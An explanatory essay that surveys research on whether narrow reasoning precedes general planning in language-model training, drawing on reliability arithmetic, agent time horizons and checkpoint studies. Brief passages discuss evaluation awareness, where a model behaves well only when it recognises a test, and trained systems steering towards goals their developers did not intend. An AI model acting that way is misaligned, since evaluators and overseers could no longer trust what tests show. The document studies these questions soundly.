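# Does narrow reasoning appear before general planning when AI models are trained?

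## What is being compared: reasoning, planning, situational awareness and agency

Large language models gain different abilities at different points in training. AI safety researchers want to know whether a model learns to solve hard problems in mathematics or code before it can plan towards a goal in unfamiliar settings. They also want to know when it gains usable knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.

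The order matters because reasoning without goals could be both useful and fairly safe. Such a system could answer scientific questions or estimate the harm in a proposed action, with fewer of the dangers of a system that acts by itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", designed to explain observations and attach probabilities to answers without pursuing goals. It would speed up research, check the actions of riskier AI systems and block the dangerous ones. Ordinary training might produce something similar for a while without anyone designing it, if strong reasoning comes well before planning. Developers would then have time to use capable non-agents to prepare for agents.

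### The four terms

**Narrow-domain reasoning** means drawing correct multi-step conclusions on self-contained problems in one field. A problem is self-contained if its statement includes everything the solver needs and nothing changes while the solver works. Examples include solving an olympiad problem and finding the bug in a forty-line function.

**General planning** means choosing and ordering actions towards a goal across unfamiliar settings, and revising them as results come in. For example, someone moving a small firm's accounts to new software has to find out which files exist, decide what to move first, and revise the plan when an import fails.

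Researchers disagree about how different reasoning and planning are. Bengio and colleagues treat planning as "a special kind of reasoning" that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that "reasoning is not planning". They model step-by-step reasoning as a greedy rule that, in state s, takes the action a with the highest local score û(s, a), which reflects how good the next step looks. They then prove that if the score prefers action a to action b in some state, one can construct a task where only b leads to any reward, so the greedy rule gets nothing while the best route gets an arbitrarily large reward. In some of these tasks, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route. On their account, planning requires looking ahead, using the value of later outcomes to make the present choice, and committing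 only to the next action before thinking again.

Wang and colleagues also tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with questions whose answers lay several links away in a graph of facts. As the number of links grew, accuracy dropped quickly under the greedy rule and more slowly with lookahead. When they forced a correct first step, the methods did equally well, so most of the lost accuracy came from early choices.

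The proof is sound, but it covers only short-sighted choice, not everything called reasoning. A model that writes out two routes, compares where they lead and then picks one is reasoning in the everyday sense and planning in the proof's sense. The broader usage of Bengio and colleagues seems better. But if planning is a kind of reasoning, it can never come before all reasoning, so part of the answer is true by definition. The contrast between *narrow* and *general* remains open, since a system might excel at olympiad problems and do the accounts badly, or the other way round.

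The contrast between narrow and general is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects to an earlier scheme with only two categories, "narrow" and "general", and offers a five-level scale based on how wide a range of tasks a system masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes this scale. Anyone who claims that general planning has appeared should therefore say how general it is.

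**Situational awareness** is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, treat it as a skill that can be tested from behaviour and distinguish it from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. At the advanced end of their spectrum, a model can use facts about how its supervisors will react, how people probably trained it and where copies of it may run. *Taken out of context* (2023) requires less of the model, which must be aware that it is a model and able to recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. The part of situational awareness that involves telling tests from real use is called **evaluation awareness**, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures it separately. It matters for safety because a model that recognises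 a test may behave well only during the test.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. At the first level, a system can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell operating contexts apart, and at the third, it understands how its own training works. At the fourth, it can reason about how its outputs will affect its own future, and at the fifth, it can predict its own behaviour. There is no reason to expect all five to appear at once, so anyone asking when situational awareness appears needs to specify a level.

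Situational awareness also needs a test that a model cannot pass from memory alone. If a developer trains a model on sentences that name the model and its maker, the model will do well on a quiz about both. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025 and found that the problem of telling self-knowledge from memorisation was unresolved. They split situational awareness into self-knowledge, inference and action. The quiz is a poor test of self-knowledge and does not test the other two.

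An **agent** is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. Older definitions are broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote one from a 1995 textbook that covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent more narrowly, as having a goal, a memory that persists, an interface for observing and acting, and a "policy generator", which works out a course of action on the spot instead of following one that a programmer wrote beforehand. A bare language model, which turns a prompt into a reply and keeps nothing afterwards, does not meet this definition.

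### Four cases at the borders

A chess engine plans by searching through sequences of moves, scoring the positions they lead to, playing one move and searching again after the reply. Bengio and colleagues also count a chess-playing AI as goal-directed, since it prefers winning to losing. But the engine's planning is not general, because it covers one domain, whose rules its programmers supplied in full. Foster draws the line here, between classical planners, which search within a model of the world that engineers wrote for them, and modern agents, which must also work out, as they act, what a tool will do or whether they can undo a step.

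A neural network can propose a strong chess move instantly, with no visible search. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies and did not count good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead or strategic planning. They distinguished look-ahead, which explores concrete continuations, from strategic planning, which organises many moves around a longer-term aim. Similarly, a good answer from a language model does not show whether any planning went into it.

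A theorem prover, which searches for a proof of a formal statement, is about as pure a case of narrow-domain reasoning as exists. It may still try a lemma, abandon it and go back to an earlier branch, so it also does some planning inside its domain. But its environment never changes unexpectedly, because the rules of logic are fixed, and a failed branch wastes only computing time. Its successes are therefore weak evidence of general planning, however hard the theorem.

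Suppose a chatbot can write a sensible plan for moving a household abroad but cannot book a van. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a similar gap between an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades and one that executes them. The chatbot lacks the means to act, but it is less clear whether it lacks general planning, because a good first plan shows only that it can choose and order steps. To see whether it can also revise a plan, someone has to tell it that the consulate has no appointments until May and ask what to do now. If the second plan is as good as the first, the chatbot is a general planner but not an agent.

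Here, a non-agentic period means one in which systems reason well but plan too poorly to act as agents. A chatbot that plans well but has no tools does not belong to such a period, since a programmer could connect it to tools in an afternoon.

The last case is a software agent that works for a day from one instruction. It reads code, writes a change, runs the tests and tries another approach when they fail. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, attributes the autonomy of such a system to how it is configured rather than to which tools it has. People can set up a coding agent to complete many steps from a single prompt. This system is an agent on any of the definitions above. It may not be a *general* planner, because it works only on code and might do badly at another long task, such as organising a conference.

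### The parts of agency

These cases are possible because the parts of agency can be in different systems. Agency can conveniently be divided into goals, the ability to act, situational awareness and planning capacity. In a car with satellite navigation, the driver has a destination and steers, while the device tracks the car's position and works out the route. A person who asks a chatbot for a plan and then follows it divides these parts in much the same way.

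Bengio and colleagues divide agency differently, into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. This division suits their argument that removing any one of the three would remove most of the risk of losing control. It is too coarse to help answer whether narrow reasoning appears before planning, because both fall under intelligence.

In AI systems, the other components are joined by a **scaffold**, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned to model human text is not goal-directed, and developers usually add goal-directedness in later training. Yet a scaffold can make even the untuned model work towards a goal by writing that goal into every prompt. A user could turn their own Scientist AI into an agent in a similar way, by repeatedly asking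 it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back what happened. Agency can thus come from outside the model at any time. Planning capacity is more worth tracking through training, since a scaffold can supply goals and tools far more easily than good judgement about what to do next.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Training begins with pretraining. The model starts as a network of random numbers, called parameters, and pretraining adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In preference training, such as DPO, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts tasks whose answers a program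 can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented one such process in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the larger size has 32 billion parameters. Its first reasoning version went through these stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount or time |
|---|---|---|
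| Pretraining | Web text, scientific papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens, about 45 days |
| Midtraining | Selected mathematics, code, question answering | 100 billion tokens per run, two parallel runs, about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 100 billion tokens, about 1 day |
| Post-training | SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | about 9 days |

Training stages overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. When a model shows reasoning before post-training, it may be because the developer included examples of reasoning in the earlier training data. Ettinger and colleagues also trained several models from the same base, including a "Think" model that reasons at length before answering and an "Instruct" model that gives short replies and calls outside software. The developer's choices therefore partly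 determine which abilities get attention, and when.

A **checkpoint** is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Researchers can test it as they would the finished model. A task's **emergence time** is the first checkpoint that passes a set score on that task. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, but many developers publish only the final model or none at all, so most evidence from checkpoints comes from small open models.

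### Three meanings of "before"

"Reasoning appears before planning" can mean that reasoning appears earlier in a training run, in smaller models, or in earlier generations of models. Testing this within a training run means comparing checkpoints of a single model. Testing it across model sizes means comparing finished small models with finished large ones, and testing it across generations means comparing what the systems available in different years could do.

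These scales may differ even on when a single task emerges. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked simple tasks during the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that the tasks emerged at different times in different models but in much the same order. The order itself could change for abilities as different as narrow reasoning and general planning.

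In an invented example, a company trains a small model and a large one on the same data in the same order, with most of the mathematics near the end. During training, it tests both models on a mathematics exam and a set of errands in unfamiliar office software. The small model passes the exam at the end of training but never completes the errands. The large model completes the errands halfway through training and passes the exam only after it reaches the mathematics. The company releases only the large model, in June.

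| Scale | Comparison | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Checkpoints of the large model | Planning first |
| Model size | Finished small model and finished large model | Reasoning first |
| Calendar time | What the public can use | Both together, in June |

All three rows describe the same two models correctly.

The scales also serve different purposes. Steps within a run are the best guide to how learning works, because the model and the recipe stay fixed. But gaps within a run are short in calendar time. At Olmo 3's average pace, a gap of 500 billion tokens in pretraining would last about four days. Calendar time matters most to anyone hoping to use capable non-agents, but on that scale the causes are hard to separate, because a new generation may differ from the last in size, data, post-training and scaffold all at once.

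People give three main answers to this question. One is that narrow reasoning comes first, and general planning follows once a model has enough simpler skills to build on. Another is that both grow together, because solving hard problems already takes planning. The third is that there is no natural order, and which one a model acquires first depends on its training data and rewards.

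## Three answers and the reasons for them

### Reasoning first

A model improves in training only where it gets feedback on whether its output was right. The argument that reasoning comes first starts from how unevenly that feedback arrives. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated how much information this feedback provides. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. The figure drops to about 3 bits once the model can use context to narrow down the next token. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model completes a whole attempt before it gets a single pass-or-fail result, which provides at most one bit.

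Longer attempts use more tokens to get that one bit of feedback. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half would use a million. He mainly compares pretraining with reinforcement learning, but the difference between tasks within reinforcement learning matters more for the order in which abilities appear. On his figures, a mathematics problem gives roughly 40 to 80 times as much feedback per token as the software task. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore get good reasoning well before good long-range planning, even if both take the same number of graded attempts to learn.

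In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei states the point as a law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Tests can check a program in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a firm reorganised its accounts well.

Ord gives several reasons to discount his own argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and much of what it learns from web text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which weakens his argument most here because they can divide a long task into milestones and check each one. But the developer then chooses the milestones, which is a large part of planning, so the model mostly practises a series of short tasks.

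The argument also rests on a shortage of data. People publish finished proofs and working programs, but seldom the failed attempts that led to them. To train agents, developers want **trajectories**, step-by-step records of an agent's actions and their results. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a 560-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes such records as extremely scarce in real text. Meituan's team found that without them, a model explores inefficiently once reinforcement learning begins. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) identifies the same shortage as the main bottleneck for long tasks, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) adds that the usable trajectories are concentrated in a few kinds of task. According to *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), short trajectories can show a model how to explore or check its work over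 a few steps, but training data for long tasks also has to show how those habits connect from one stage to the next.

The web is full of tutorials and project diaries, and Meituan's team made use of them. But a tutorial describes the approach that worked and rarely shows anyone choosing between alternatives. The team had to rewrite such texts as artificial exchanges between a user and an agent with tools before training on them.

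The remaining premise is that planning is built out of reasoning steps, much as Bengio and colleagues hold, so one bad inference can spoil a plan. Some training recipes follow this logic. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a search agent whose developers trained basic skills first and long interaction with an environment second. However, they counted planning among the basic skills, so their recipe puts acting last but doesn't separate planning from reasoning. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the agent worse, while mixing in general instruction data helped. Its developers credit the step-by-step reasoning and careful following of constraints that the general data teaches. This supports the idea that agents depend on broad competence, but it is weaker support for the claim that *advanced* reasoning has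 to come first, since following constraints doesn't require advanced mathematics.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes persistence, dexterity and adaptability as a rival set of building blocks. Scores on its simple test of adaptability, borrowed from developmental psychology, correlated at r = 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The result is preliminary, and almost any two abilities that improve in newer models will correlate. Still, if long tasks depend on adaptability, training on mathematics problems may not be the quickest way to develop it.

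### The pessimistic version

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), takes the view furthest. He argues that a language model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data and problems very similar to them. It solves a short problem by applying a memorised template. A long task may also start close to a template, but each step adds details, until the state of the task is very complex to describe in terms of the templates. For Ruthenis, genuine agency means continuing to pursue the goal past that point. He thought models were still terrible at this, and pointed to coding agents that broke down in complicated codebases and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops and escaped by accident. On his account, more templates would delay the breakdown but not prevent it.

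If that were right, AI would reason well but lack agency until somebody found a different approach to building it. But finding a long mathematical proof also takes a model far from any template, so a model that can do it has covered a long inferential distance. Ruthenis saw this and made an exception, saying that if AI "solved" mathematics, the other predictions might fail too. AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument as Ruthenis made it in 2025 no longer fits the best models, but they are still consistent with the weaker claim that distance makes tasks harder, so that long tasks come later than short ones.

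### Both together

Suppose someone trying to prove a theorem guesses a lemma that would imply it, looks for a counterexample to the lemma and finds one. They weaken the lemma, then check whether the weaker version still implies the theorem. They have set a subgoal, run into a surprise and revised the plan. Training on hard problems rewards these habits whether or not the developer intends to teach planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them, and an agentic task as one that requires planning the actions and then executing them.

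This view also requires the habits to carry over, so that learning to abandon a lemma that isn't working helps a model learn to abandon a failed import. Opponents answer that a proof problem comes with all the information needed to solve it. Meituan's team calls traditional reasoning "largely environment-free". Backtracking in a proof, they argue, doesn't teach a model to find out which files exist or to be careful with a step it cannot undo.

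Some early evidence suggests that both sides are partly right. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, read transcripts of 31 failed runs from an agent built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from a newer model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that newer agents were much better at logical reasoning and at adapting to mistakes, where older ones tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when they had to seek out information or had no clear feedback. The ability to revise a plan seems to have improved alongside reasoning, while the ability to seek out information lagged. But the newer models differed from the older ones in many ways besides reasoning, so the transcripts can't show that one improvement caused the other.

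Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, approaches the question through goals in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He starts from the fact that unforeseen obstacles keep arising. A system that switches to a new target at each obstacle won't finish a long project, so one that finishes must keep steering back to the same target. Soares calls this steering "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which describes only outward behaviour. People might say that a blender wanted to blend apples, for example, if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks that skill at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same, and that gaining the skill without the wanting would be contradictory or at least extremely surprising. He adds that the target need not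 be the one the developers intended.

This ties planning to goal-directedness. Tying either one to narrow reasoning requires a further premise, which Soares only hints at. He grants that a chess program already shows a little of both long-range skill and wanting, and he describes the gap between chess and the wider world as one of degree. By that standard, a theorem prover that returns to its theorem after every failed lemma also shows a little of both, and reasoning, planning and wanting all lie on one continuum. But a long task may involve few surprises. Someone designing a bridge may reason for months while conditions at the site stay the same. If goal-directedness comes from handling surprises rather than from working on long tasks, a system could become very good at design and remain a poor agent.

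Another objection is that the goal may come from the user rather than the model. When a user keeps asking a Scientist AI for the next step, the user's question sets the goal, and a different question would set a different one. Soares's side can reply that nobody can plan fully in advance for a complicated world, because there are too many possible outcomes. Someone has to consult the reasoner again after every surprise, and the combined system then steers towards a target, wherever that target is stored. Both points seem correct, and together they support a narrower conclusion. Whatever completes long tasks behaves like an agent, but the trained model within it may have no fixed goals of its own.

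### The arithmetic of reliability

A quite different route to "together" needs no claim about transfer or wanting. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. To find the length that the model finishes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

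When p is close to 1, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues give the general formula, with any success rate s in place of 0.5.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps finished half the time | Chance of finishing 5 steps | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 59% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 69 | 95% | 13% |
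| 0.999 | 693 | 99.5% | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99.95% | 98% |

As per-step accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the score on five-step problems rises only from 95% to 99.5%, so that benchmark looks saturated, while the 200-step errand goes from usually failing to usually working. The model has had one ability all along and has become more reliable at it, but someone watching only the two scores would conclude that reasoning came first and that planning then appeared rather suddenly.

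So the fact that models succeed at long tasks later is not by itself evidence for a separate planning ability. The arithmetic is also a problem for the other side, because even if reasoning and planning are one ability, a model can go through a period when it does very well on short problems but fails at long tasks. To anyone using the model, this would look just like a non-agentic period.

Ord (2025) made a similar argument in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, with minutes in place of steps. METR had estimated time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, which makes its 50% horizon a kind of half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. If so,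 the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Under the same assumption, its 99% horizon would be about 50 seconds.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence for the formula's two assumptions: that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

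### Are errors independent, and are they final?

Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The word served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model could fail only in execution.

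They ran this first on small open models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn almost perfectly right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, gave the correct total less than half the time. If it had kept a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so its accuracy per turn was dropping as the task went on. To find out whether length or earlier mistakes caused the drop, the researchers rewrote the record of previous turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse models did at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but even open models above 200 billion parameters did worse after errors.

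The independence assumption therefore failed, and long tasks are harder than the formula predicts. Prompting models to reason step by step did not stop the self-conditioning. But versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training favors success at the task over continuing the earlier pattern, or that dropping old thoughts from the record reduces the influence of earlier mistakes. In either case, training intended for reasoning removed an obstacle to long tasks, as we would expect under the "together" answer.

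Frontier models from 2025 took a related test, adding up as many numbers as possible in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The test supplied the plan, so these figures measure how many given steps a model can execute reliably, but not how well it chooses steps itself.

Evidence from real tasks soon counted against a constant failure rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate implies about three times. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the METR data. In that curve the chance of getting through t minutes is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the timescale. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on.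 Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had a longer λ but much the same k, so they seemed to fail less at every point in a task, with no change in how the risk develops as the task goes on. That would fit the idea of one ability becoming more reliable.

But the failure rate can also appear to fall because some tasks are riskier than others. If half the tasks in a set carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%, average success is 63% on ten-minute tasks and 27% on hour-long ones, with nearly all the hour-long successes coming from the easier kind. If every task carried the same constant risk, 63% success at ten minutes would imply only 6% at an hour. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it works, though its risk never changes within any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026),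 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no one can tell the two explanations apart from curves like METR's, however good the data.

Repeated runs can help test whether risk changes during a task. If risk per minute is constant, an agent's chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals its chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If two successes are more likely than that, risk rises during the task. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. In an older release of the data, all five frontier models showed rising risk when he compared runs launched at different times. In a newer release, three out of five did, and when he used only tasks that people had been timed on, the result disappeared for all ten frontier models. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a longer task is like a shorter one continued.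 Even if the result holds, the cause might be compounding mistakes, or long tasks might get harder faster than the time people take on them suggests. The evidence is stronger for Zhao's negative finding that nobody has shown that agents become steadier as a task proceeds.

The remaining assumption, that a mistake is final, is false because agents run tests and fix bugs. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step becomes (1 − p)(1 − c), ignoring the extra work of repairs. An agent with p = 0.99 that repairs nine mistakes in ten has an effective error rate of 0.001 and can go 693 steps instead of 69. So a model can gain the same tenfold increase in length by making a tenth as many mistakes or by learning to fix nine in ten.

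A model that makes fewer slips has improved an ability it already had. Noticing that a plan has failed and changing course is part of the definition of general planning, so a model that improves this way has gained a new ability, or at least much more of an existing one. A horizon curve looks the same in both cases. A sudden jump in performance on long tasks could therefore happen without any new ability, but Kwa and colleagues read transcripts in which newer agents adapted better to mistakes, which suggests that this is not the full explanation.

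### Training decides

A third possibility is that the order reflects what companies have paid for, whereas the first two views attribute it to the abilities themselves. Models learn what their data and rewards contain. From 2024 onwards, developers had plenty of checkable mathematics and code but few trajectories (records of a model carrying out a task step by step), so their models became good at reasoning. Had developers started with trajectories, their models might have been mediocre at mathematics but good at running errands. Ord's work on feedback also supports this reading. He notes that the great successes of reinforcement learning, olympiad mathematics and software engineering, are in "the precise topics that labs chose" for extra training.

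Developers can test the idea by changing the training data. Meituan's team added artificial trajectories to LongCat's midtraining. They made some from tutorials and others by running chains of tool calls in small simulated environments. To teach planning, they also took finished trajectories, generated alternatives at each decision and trained the model to reason about which to pick. They then compared the new recipe with the old one on τ²-Bench, where a model uses software tools to help simulated customers. With the new recipe, the model was more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts.

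A small amount of the right data may help a lot. *daVinci-Agency* took its examples from chains of pull requests, the successive changes that programmers propose to a shared project, because each change builds on the last. A model trained on 239 such examples improved by over 148% relative to one trained on 66,000 examples of another kind. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Its developers pretrained a computer-using agent on long screen recordings, and the agent benefited slightly from being allowed more steps, with its success rate rising from 14.1% with 20 steps to 15.8% with 50.

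But all of these projects started from a model that could already read, write and reason. Meituan kept its original data mix to protect general reasoning and added the agent data to it. These projects moved planning somewhat earlier in training, but it still came after reasoning. Agent-only fine-tuning failed in *ZGCM-1*, which suggests that reversing the order might not work.

Defenders can answer that engineers chose the sequence. *ZGCM-1* compared training on general data first with mixing general and agent data throughout, and a mixed schedule is designed to give neither ability a head start. Game-playing networks can plan without solving any problems in words, which shows that planning within one domain does not have to come after verbal reasoning. These replies do not show that the order can be fully reversed, because none of these studies trained a model that planned well across unfamiliar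 settings but reasoned badly. Until someone does, the evidence better supports "training decides" as a claim about the size of the gap than about its direction.

This view could also be made to fit any result, since any order can be attributed to the training data. But it does make a prediction that could prove false, which is that two models of the same size trained on different data mixtures should acquire these abilities in different orders. Liu and colleagues found that different models learned simple tasks in a similar order. This is some evidence against the view, though the abilities discussed here differ from each other much more than those tasks do.

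"Reasoning first" and "training decides" agree about much of the present but disagree about whether the causes of the gap will last. Money can fix a shortage of trajectories. *IQuest-Q1* describes building more than a million runnable software tasks, setting an agent to work on each and keeping the valid, complete trajectories. Slow feedback is harder to fix, because an attempt at a month-long project gets only one verdict, at the end, unless someone finds good ways to judge it along the way. If the shortage of data is the main cause of the gap, the gap should close as companies produce more trajectories. If slow feedback is the main cause, agents should continue to lag at the longest tasks even when trajectories are plentiful.

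### What each answer predicts

Because each added step lowers the chance of finishing a task, comparing short exam questions with long errands cannot show which of the three answers is right. A fair test has to compare tasks with the same number of steps, such as a 100-step proof and a 100-step errand in unfamiliar software. The gap in performance should then mostly close if "together" is right and remain if "reasoning first" is right.

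The arguments above barely address situational awareness directly, but each can be extended to it. If reasoning comes first because text is plentiful, models should also learn early what language models are, but become able to use those facts only once they can plan. If reasoning and planning grow together, usable self-knowledge should rise with success at long tasks, because getting around obstacles requires information about the system's own abilities and circumstances. If the order depends on training, the timing of situational awareness depends on how much the training data contains about the model and the tests it will face.

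| Evidence | Reasoning first | Both together | Training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one model | Self-contained problems improve well before unfamiliar errands, even with equal numbers of steps | With equal numbers of steps, both improve at about the same time | The order or the gap changes when developers change the data or rewards |
| Model size | Small models reason well; only larger ones plan well | Larger models improve at both, and long tasks improve sharply once errors become rare | A small model trained on trajectories can plan better than a larger one trained without them |
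| Model generations | Agents keep lagging behind reasoning scores | Any lag is mostly due to task length and shrinks as reliability rises | The lag shrinks when companies invest in agent data and environments |
| Situational awareness | Facts about itself come early; using them comes late, with planning | Use of self-knowledge rises with success at long tasks | Early or late, depending on what the training data contains about the model and its tests |

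## Do abilities appear in a fixed order during training?

Checkpoints give the most direct evidence of the order in which a model learns things, but that evidence is limited to small open models and simple skills.

### Ninety-one small tasks

Liu and colleagues tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They proposed that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them, even though nobody arranges pretraining text like a school course.

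The researchers wrote 91 tasks, easy enough for a model with a billion parameters to solve eventually. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or working out whom "she" refers to in a sentence. The other 38 combine simple operations. In one, the model has to change "run" to "running" and write it in capitals. In another, it has to translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards. The prompt includes a few worked examples, and only an exactly correct answer counts.

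Liu and colleagues tested models from four open families, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 checkpoints of each model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training (the Pythia models trained on only 300 billion). They give the number of models as nine, which would make 36 pairs, but they report results for 45 pairs, the number ten models would make. Their results table does contain ten models, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that is missing from their list of models.

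They define emergence time formally. If a(t) is the accuracy of model m on task τ at training step t, then the emergence time is

t\*(τ, m) = the smallest t for which a(t) > θ

where θ is a fixed score, 80% in the main comparison. A task that a model never passes gets a time just after the end of the run.

Copying came first, followed by other simple string operations, picking facts out of a passage, and resolving pronouns. Logic and world knowledge generally came later. Multistep arithmetic and the more complex reasoning tasks came last.

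### How closely the models agree

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and computed Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n tasks and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five tasks:

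| Task | Model A passes at (billion tokens) | Model B passes at (billion tokens) | Rank in A | Rank in B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 20 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plurals | 60 | 240 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Capital cities | 80 | 180 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Translation | 160 | 700 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 400 | 500 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Model B takes longer to learn every ability, sometimes four times as long, but this doesn't affect ρ, which depends only on the order.

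The average correlation over the 45 real pairs was 0.81. The lowest, 0.64, was between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M, the largest and smallest models in the set, and the highest was 0.93. This is strong agreement, but if 91 tasks have no ties, a correlation of 0.81 still allows a typical task to sit about 16 places higher or lower in one list than in the other. Some of the agreement also arises simply because tasks that neither model ever passes share last place in both lists. For example, most combinations that involve spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout training.

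Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, provide an early test of whether training data decides the order. They belong to the same family and have 7 billion parameters each, but Amber's training data leans towards natural language and Crystal's towards code. The orders in which they learned simple skills correlated at 0.87, so a large change in the data left the order mostly intact. This counts against the "training decides" answer. The change was still modest for testing that answer, because both models learned mainly from things people had written and neither developer built its training data around records of agents at work.

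### Parts before combinations

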